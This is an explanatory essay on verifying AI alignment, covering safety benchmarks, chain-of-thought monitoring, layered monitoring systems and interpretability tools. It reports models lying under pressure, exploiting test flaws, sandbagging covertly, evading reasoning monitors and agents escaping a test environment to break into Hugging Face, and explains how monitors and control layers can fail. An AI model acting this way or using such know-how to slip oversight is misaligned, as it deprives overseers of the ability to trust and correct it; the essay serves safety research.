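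They also found that two benchmarks gave more similar rankings if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, than if they were meant to measure the same thing. This may explain some high correlations, and it may have affected the 2024 results. The correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.81 to 0.33 when chat models wrote their own answers and a judge scored the answers only for truth, though it was 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative. Format can't explain every high correlation, because MT-Bench uses written answers and still correlated at 0.79.

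The 2024 study's first author later followed its advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tried to separate honesty from knowledge. It gave each model a reason to state something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement, then asked about the same fact three times without that pressure to establish what the model believed. A statement that contradicted this belief counted as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with training computation, while honesty had a correlation of −0.60.

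Some small models may look honest because they know less, so the negative figure should be read with some caution. Under this definition, a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, and the honesty score counts only lies against a model. Capability can therefore still affect a benchmark built to exclude it, in this case by making more capable models look less honest.

The same problem affects tests of AI agents, where counting every failure to act as safe would reward incompetence. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safe choices from inability to act in eight models that operate a phone. General skill correlated 0.91 with whether a model produced a relevant action at a risky moment, but only 0.24 with whether that action was safe. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but 88.0% of Claude's relevant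 actions at risky moments were safe, compared with 31.4% of MobileAgent's.

Other tests of behaviour also found weak links between safety and capability. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents are inclined towards dangerous actions, the correlation between safety and general ability was only about 0.10. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's particular circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, more capable agents were generally safer on long computer tasks, especially those using companies' closed models. Better safety training at those companies might explain this, and capability alone did not make the agents reliably safe.

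Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show that a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend heavily on how the benchmark is scored. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for agents. One, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised safe ones. On the benchmark's main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

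The choice of models mattered as much. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. The second change could be due to chance, so the data don't show whether newer models behave differently. These findings are a reason not to read much into any single correlation, including those in the 2024 table near its 0.4 threshold.

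The Center for AI Safety has since applied the separation in its public dashboard. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the dashboard has a Risk Index that averages six tests of risky behaviour, including MASK, MACHIAVELLI and a test of overconfidence. The index leaves out the benchmarks that scored worst in the 2024 study. But Wang and colleagues found that agent-safety benchmarks rank the same models quite differently, so an average can hide a serious weakness in one area.

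Ren and colleagues' simplest recommendation, to publish every new benchmark's correlation with general capability, is now easy to follow. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing time on advanced graphics processors and released all their scores, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see whether it ranks them as the capability tests do.

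## Reliance on monitoring models in use

Since benchmarks can't show that training has produced an aligned model, developers also monitor models in use. This is the second line of defence in DeepMind's agenda, where Shah and colleagues assume that training may have failed and use monitors to limit the harm. OpenAI gave monitoring a similar role when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an "additional layer of protection". OpenAI monitors complete records of the model's work inside the company and has extended monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. The extended monitoring uses significant computing power.

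The amount of undetected harm depends on both how often a model attempts harm and how often monitors miss it. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 100 of its ten million daily tasks, and monitors miss 1% of the attempts. One attempt a day gets through. If its successor makes only 50 attempts a day but monitors miss 10% of them, five get through. A model can therefore be better aligned than its predecessor and still do more undetected harm. Critics object that developers now rely heavily on monitoring to make up for the unsolved alignment problem, and that monitoring gets weaker as models improve.

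### Why developers read a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI reads these steps, usually along with the model's actions, and flags signs of misbehaviour. For example, a coding agent's program may pass every test while the agent's reasoning shows that it exploited a flaw in the tests. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading the reasoning of a model such as OpenAI's o3-mini could catch far more of this cheating than watching its actions and outputs alone, even when a weaker model, GPT-4o, did the reading. This is encouraging for efforts to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

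Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning stays informative. The model must need to write its reasoning down to do difficult tasks, and training must not encourage it to write misleading reasoning. A developer who penalised incriminating passages would teach the model to leave them out, and could not tell whether it had also stopped making the plans they revealed. OpenAI therefore tries to reward results without grading the reasoning. It also hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

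Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Jakub Pachocki, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, supported monitoring models' chains of thought in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They called the method promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Later that year, Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that new training procedures, new data or larger models might make such monitoring less effective, and proposed tests to track this.

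In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported an early, reassuring result from tests that told models how to reason, for example without using a certain word. A model that can't follow such instructions is probably also bad at disguising its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards results, reduced models' ability to follow the instructions more than tenfold.

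### What OpenAI said about Astra

Six months later the picture had changed. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argued that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how AI generalises from its training, so checking whether alignment methods worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves. He called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for doing this and said that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

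- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

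The third cause is the hardest to avoid, because it is an improvement in pretraining that developers want. A model that can do more reasoning internally needs to write out less of it, which leaves less text for a monitor to check.

The measurements support him. When its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra controlled it as instructed in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are not comparable with March's 0.3%, because control falls as reasoning gets longer. The Stack noted that Astra's system card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. It found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the danger was largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

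OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra, which weakens its capability tests as well as its monitoring.

Loss of monitorability also weakens the evidence that training worked. OpenAI reported that Astra is better aligned than Sol, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags would also have halved if Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitors had caught half as much. Mowshowitz raised this objection in *Astra is hard to monitor*, arguing that the decline in monitorability invalidated some of the system card's main evidence of alignment. That decline probably does not explain the whole improvement. By his account of the card, monitors that see only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models,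 so the drop in flags is more believable for misbehaviour that shows up in actions. The flags offer little reassurance about deliberate underperformance, which may leave no suspicious action.

### What the essay left out

Mowshowitz welcomed Pachocki's candour but listed possible causes that Pachocki had not discussed. Astra's architecture had changed. Its training data probably included many published accounts of companies monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI might also have changed the environments in which it trained the model, or how intensively it used them. Mowshowitz added that a company can accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI has disclosed such accidents with some earlier models, though it found no clear loss of monitorability.

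The architecture drew the most attention. Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", in which a model processes the same text several times before it writes anything, leaving no written trace of the extra computation. Some outsiders feared that Astra did most of its reasoning this way, and several softened their criticism after Pachocki said that the depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Fortune (2026) reported that several experts worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

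Tomek Korbak, who studied monitorability at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. Mowshowitz doubted that this fully explained the drop, which was much larger than the earlier trend would predict. He also noted that control over reasoning had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced it. He hoped OpenAI was wrong, because a company can undo a mistake in training, but if capability alone caused the decline, every company that builds a better model will lose some of its ability to monitor it.

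A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), added to the list of causes. It found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought. At least some of the causes Mowshowitz suspected are therefore real in general, though the study does not show how much each contributed to Astra's decline. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

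### How much weight monitoring should bear

Around the time of Pachocki's essay, the researcher Michael Chen wrote that "all three pillars of a safety case look about to fall". He expected highly capable, poorly monitorable and dubiously aligned agents to work autonomously inside the world's most important organisations. These three traits roughly correspond to the inability, supervision and incentives arguments in DeepMind's agenda. A developer that can no longer rely on inability needs one of the other two arguments, and OpenAI has used its monitoring to support both.

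Others disagreed about whether the method deserved so much effort. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the chain of thought "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop" for long-term safety, and thought any strategy that requires it to stay readable would eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't give up something useful before they have a replacement, and that researchers can measure how far to trust it. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, called it the best current tool for safety. Korbak said it had "no good substitute now".

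Achiam's argument doesn't help a company decide what to do with Astra, though he may be right about the long term. Ryan Greenblatt gave a practical reason to preserve readable reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers involved, thought the investigation would have been much weaker without it.

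Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* reported in October that three researchers OpenAI had dismissed were calling on companies to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation, and that their safety concerns played no part.

### One layer among several

OpenAI can reply that it never meant to rely on written reasoning alone. In March it listed chain-of-thought monitoring alongside safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system OpenAI had built by October. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, a reviewing model reads its reasoning and actions, an investigating agent examines the full record, and people respond to serious cases.

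OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through this system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the internet during training. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is stronger evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the replay should find. Both cases involved an escape, which leaves traces in a model's actions, so neither shows how well the system would detect a model that was quietly doing bad work.

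The value of extra monitoring layers depends on how a developer connects them. If three independent layers each catch 90% of misbehaviour and each checks everything, together they miss one case in 1,000. If each layer checks only what the previous one flags, all three must flag a case for it to reach a person, and the system catches only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. DeepMind's pair of monitors uses the second arrangement because checking everything thoroughly costs too much. The layers also aren't independent if several of them rely on the same reasoning.

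Pachocki thinks OpenAI can improve monitoring. He proposed studying how different training objectives interact with the ways a model uses computation while it works, and training monitors that read both the model's reasoning and its internal activity. Developers could also use a smaller model that reasons for longer. Inc. Russia reported OpenAI's earlier finding that such a model sometimes matches a stronger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason not to choose it.

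Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe the most direct remedy so far, a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits. The reward uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. They have not shown that it can reverse a decline that occurs because a more capable model needs to write less reasoning.

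### Measuring whether the decline has stopped

Developers would need to measure the share of known misbehaviour that monitors catch at a fixed false alarm rate. A monitor could catch all misbehaviour by flagging every task, but at ten million tasks a day even a 1% false alarm rate produces 100,000 alerts. Developers would also need to report separate results for monitors that see only reasoning, only actions, or both, since better monitoring of actions can hide a loss of information from the reasoning. Measuring how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it controls that reasoning, can give indirect but earlier warning.

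| Measure | Latest published evidence | Sign that the decline has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour caught at a fixed false alarm rate | Monitorability lower for Astra than for Sol | No fall in a more capable successor |
| Ability without written reasoning | Astra solves maths problems that take people about 30 minutes | Stays well below what a harmful task requires |
| Control over reasoning | 1.7%, then 16.1%, then 60.9% in successive OpenAI models | No further rise at the same length of reasoning |

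The 30-minute figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute did not complete its tests of how easily monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. The third measure is also imperfect because, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's November study found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at avoiding monitors.

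In November OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at avoiding chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI did not seem to have a plan to fix the problem. That is too strong, given the proposals above, but OpenAI had not shown that any of them worked on a released model.

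OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises, but the promise does not include a figure. In November Pachocki suggested a basis for such a figure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

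draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and asked every leading company to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. A company that knew it could estimate from pretraining alone how much a new model would be able to do without leaving a written trace, and decide whether to continue before it had trained the model to act on its own.

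## Reliance on interpretability to verify alignment

If models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers who want to know how a model reaches its decisions will have to examine the computation itself. All three companies have planned for this, and Anthropic's 2023 agenda relied on interpretability to distinguish an aligned model from one that only appears aligned. Critics doubt the tools will be ready in time, and some doubt they can ever verify alignment.

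### The hope for an independent check

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that developers cannot rely on a model's outward behaviour to tell whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model's behaviour would be misleading. He compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but should not be depended on. He wanted interpretability to become an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find any tendency to lie or seek power, along with many other flaws. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

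Such a scan is useful only if it stays independent of training. Machine learning researchers keep a "test set" of examples out of a model's training to measure what it has learned rather than memorised. Amodei wanted interpretability to play this role for alignment. A developer who trained a model to avoid suspicious internal patterns might remove the patterns without changing the aims behind them. OpenAI avoids grading its models' written reasoning for the same reason.

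Using the scan too often can also make it less reliable. A developer might adjust the training each time a misaligned model fails a scan, then scan it again. The adjustments might change how the model looks inside but not what it is inclined to do. If each scan has an independent 20% chance of missing the problem, the chance that the model passes within ten scans is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Amodei therefore recommended that companies treat scans of their production models like a hidden test and limit how often the results influence training.

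### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is called a neuron. Most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, rather than to one concept each as researchers once hoped. This happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition.

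A linear probe looks for one property that its builder has chosen in advance:

1. The builder collects texts that have the property, such as harmful requests, and texts that lack it.
2. The model processes them all, and the builder records the activations x at one layer.
3. A simple program finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w·x + b high for the first group and low for the second.
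4. The builder computes the same score for new texts and flags those above a threshold.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no target property. It tries to sort the activations into separate concepts:

1. Researchers record activations from a very large amount of text, without labels.
2. They train an encoder that turns each list x into a much longer list f, often with more than 100,000 entries, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f.
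3. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and also penalises every entry of f that isn't zero. A typical version minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries), where λ sets how much sparseness matters.
4. For each entry, called a latent, researchers or another AI look at the texts that activate it most and describe what they have in common.

Because only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to specialise. Anthropic found more than 30 million such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amplifying one of them made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million were at most about 3% of the total.

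A probe can find only what its builder has examples of, which limits its use for verifying alignment because nobody has labelled examples of a superhuman AI concealing its aims. An SAE, by contrast, might turn up a concept that nobody thought to look for, which is why interpretability researchers invested so much in it.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of DeepMind's interpretability team, published a test of whether the investment in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was justified. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's latents, so they asked whether SAEs could outperform simpler methods at something useful. They reasoned that a technique that will eventually help with ambitious tasks should already make something new possible.

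The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, even when a request included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's safeguards. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for an ordinary test. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. They included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. The team expected SAEs to do best on these unfamiliar examples, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

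Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalized better than the SAE latents. Smith and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on the training and ordinary test sets and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and also did well on the ordinary test set, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the probe.

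To help explain the failure, Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. Performance dropped by only 0.0018 on the ordinary test but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar examples, more than 25 times as much. A developer who checked only familiar examples would have thought that the SAE kept nearly all the relevant information.

The team could not tell whether the SAE had missed the right ideas or the model does not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few ideas. SAEs did help in one way, by showing that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

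Smith and colleagues did not think the experiment was enough on its own to change their plans, but other results agreed with it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets. SAEs sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of other methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that promising SAE results had repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also worked on this study, so it is not fully independent of DeepMind's.

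The evidence on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs) is less settled. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple methods outperformed SAEs, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

DeepMind's team stopped giving priority to basic SAE research, though it kept SAEs as a tool. The strong performance of linear probes was encouraging for monitoring because they take little compute, and by October 2026 OpenAI was using probes in its own monitoring system. The result was less encouraging for verification, because examples of requests with harmful intent are easy to collect and the model had no reason to conceal that it had recognised one. Smith and colleagues cite research by Apollo that found linear probes also detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes, but those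 probes, too, learned from examples that people had labelled.

### How much an explanation covers

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued that researchers could explain only tiny parts of small models. Researchers in one well-known study examined why GPT-2 Small, a very small language model by today's standards, completes a certain kind of sentence with "Mary" and not "John". They did not explain why those two names were the model's candidates at all, and Segerie thought understanding the whole analysis would take a three-hour video. In another study, researchers refined their explanation of a two-layer model four times and recovered 86% of its performance, but still did not expect to reach an explanation that people could fully understand.

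Researchers get such percentages by replacing part of a model with what the explanation predicts and measuring how well the model still works. The percentages probably overstate how much researchers understand. Much of a large model's size yields only small improvements, so a far smaller model can also recover much of the performance. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* estimated that an explanation recovering about 50% of the performance of one part of an image model probably captured well under 10% of the information in it. The commenter added that researchers usually choose the parts that are easiest to explain.

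Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the limits of interpretability are permanent. They see neural networks as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not forecast by tracking molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short description could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so big. Any summary therefore has to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

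They also listed methods that had looked promising but then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different ones in another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

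Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression is strong against a complete explanation of a model but weaker against a short answer to a narrow question. DeepMind's linear probe could tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly without explaining anything else about Gemma. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a method of this sort, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the underlying mechanism. Someone has to decide which pattern to look for, so the method can't easily replace a search for unanticipated problems.

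### What a clean scan would show

One way to verify alignment is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Segerie thought this "enumerative safety" was doomed even if researchers completed the list. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns. The abilities that worry people are combinations of harmless parts. A model that understands its own situation, for example, has to know the date, its location and what its users need, and removing any of these would make it less useful.

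A deceptive model may also have no plan for betrayal at the time of the scan. Hubinger, whom Segerie quotes, compared such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle because it has never been in one. A model might behave well under supervision because this helps it gain influence, without having worked out what it would do if the supervision stopped. An accurate scan would then find no plan, but the model might still betray its developer when the opportunity came.

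How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends on how often the scan would detect a dangerous model. If the developer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and safe models always pass, the figures are:

| Share of dangerous models the scan detects | Chance that a model with a clean scan is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |
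| 99.9% | 0.025% |

A scan that catches half of all dangerous models barely halves the risk. To bring the risk below one in 1,000, it would have to catch about 99.6% of them. Researchers can measure the detection rate only on models they already know to be dangerous, and the only such models available are ones they made dangerous themselves.

### A planted flaw

In early 2025, Anthropic tested whether teams could find a hidden objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score well with the reward models used in training, even if users wouldn't want it. Three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth could send the model messages but could not inspect its weights or training data. According to Amodei, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, and the exercise gave Anthropic practical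 experience in finding flaws this way.

This exercise is better evidence for interpretability than a picture of a feature, because the teams had to find something they did not already know. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise did not show how much the interpretability tools contributed. The teams also knew that something was wrong, whereas a developer examining a new model does not. And the flaw was planted through searchable training data, while one that emerges by accident may leave no such trail.

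A stricter test would give many teams a mixture of models, most without a planted flaw, and have half the teams work without interpretability tools. Comparing the two groups would show how many more flaws the tools helped find and how many false alarms they caused. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues said SAEs might be useful for this kind of auditing.

### Tools that arrive late

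In an April 2025 essay, Amodei described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035, but wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Even if that AI arrived in 2027 and interpretability became reliable in 2030, the tools would come about three years after the systems they are meant to check.

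He proposed to narrow the gap by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. This might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. By his own dates, even a full two years would not be enough to close the gap. He argued that success is a matter of degree, and that every advance makes developers more likely to find a problem. This is a reasonable argument that interpretability reduces risk, but it does not show that interpretability can verify alignment before the first very powerful systems arrive.

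New models also make old tools less useful. DeepMind's original SAEs for Gemma's chat version were not trained on the model's own side of conversations, and they worked noticeably worse on the harmful-intent task until the team trained them further on conversations. A change of architecture could cause more difficulty. If GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, as The Information reported, researchers would have to work out what happens on each pass over the text. AI already helps describe features, and more automation may speed up the rest of the work, but researchers would then have to check the descriptions too.

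Segerie also raised a political objection. He thought that some safety research at the big companies legitimised their work on capabilities, and that interpretability especially reinforced the idea that people must build dangerous AI and then align it. He would have preferred to slow down. Amodei's essay gives the objection some support. Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such powerful systems work, but the essay does not commit Anthropic to do anything differently if interpretability misses the 2027 target. He was sceptical that companies would slow down even within democratic countries, and compared trying to slow them to stopping a freight train with a toe.

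A research target can make continued scaling look safer than it is if it lacks a stopping condition like the one Hubinger proposed in 2023. But Amodei thought that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, and that truly compelling evidence might make a slowdown possible. If he is right, progress in interpretability could strengthen the case for stopping.

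### Nanda's concession and DeepMind's change of approach

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published on 4 May 2025, Nanda wrote that he had once believed interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now expected current research to produce no highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligence, with or without interpretability. As a rough standard for high reliability, he suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Nanda leads DeepMind's interpretability team but was writing in a personal capacity.

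Nanda accepted the argument that a deceptive AI would find it easier to fake its answers than its internal computation. But he objected that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and don't apply it to interpretability. Superposition and errors in the tools would prevent confident conclusions even if models never tried to disguise their internals, and he thought these problems were no easier to solve than those of behavioural testing. He allowed for one large exception, because he could not predict what a vast number of automated researchers might discover. For superintelligence, then, his remaining hope for high reliability depends on automated alignment research, and on whether people can check its results.

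Commenters disagreed about how useful partial understanding would be. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that the explanations produced so far covered at best 20–50% of the small parts they dealt with. Someone also pointed out that an explanation can look complete but still contain information nobody has understood, for example in the exact size of each latent's activation.

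Nanda's team changed its programme that year. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In late November the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Researchers would choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for one that matters to AGI safety. They would start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning or training a probe, and design new tools only when those failed. They could still explore out of curiosity, but within a time limit, and they would then check their findings on a proxy task.

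In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper complained that interpretability researchers concentrated on toy problems and that engineers hardly used their tools. According to Segerie's summary, Casper pointed out that a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion just compared each picture with a list of forbidden concepts. He wanted researchers to judge interpretability against every other way of solving the same problem. DeepMind's team has since done this with SAEs and made the comparison a rule for later projects. Casper also complained that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in use on leading models, which is no longer true, at least for probes.

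### One source of evidence among several

Nanda still wanted companies to invest in interpretability because, he argued, its errors differ from those of behavioural tests. For example, a developer might have behavioural tests that catch 90% of dangerous models and an interpretability method that catches 50%. If their failures are independent, using both cuts the share missed from 10% to 5%. A second behavioural test that also catches 90% would add nothing if it missed the same models. A weaker method can therefore add more than a stronger one if its errors are different, but this is hard to establish when a developer combines many sources of evidence.

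Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests by countering evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. If steering weakens this recognition, researchers can see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Worse behaviour would be a clear warning, but unchanged behaviour would be less informative because the steering might not have removed the recognition completely.

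Nanda thought such methods could be valuable for powerful systems short of superintelligence, even if they never work beyond that. But he expected easier gains from other methods, starting with reading the chain of thought. One commenter agreed with most of his post but put less weight on written reasoning, because the systems that most need watching may reason in ways that leave no text. That objection has become more serious since Astra's monitorability fell, and it strengthens the case for research on internals. The same commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals would persuade other people that the model was deceptive, which would make the evidence less useful to anyone arguing for a pause.

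Hubinger replied in 2023 that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but not on the alternatives, which he thought were even harder. Richard Ngo objected that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough before it happens, and compared Segerie's demand for a clear benefit to asking Galileo to justify astronomy. Segerie answered that this defence would justify any research. He later said that some of his claims were out of date and that he had become more optimistic, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering, but he stood by his view of the field's priorities. DeepMind's results remove some of the support for that optimism.

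*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the pragmatic programme, arguing that interpretability takes more resources than simple behavioural methods, so researchers who have to beat those methods on every task will keep whatever raises a score and drop work that only produces understanding. One of its examples is a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The tool can report thoughts the model never had, and researchers can't trace an explanation to the part of the activations that produced it, so its output is a poor basis for monitoring or understanding.

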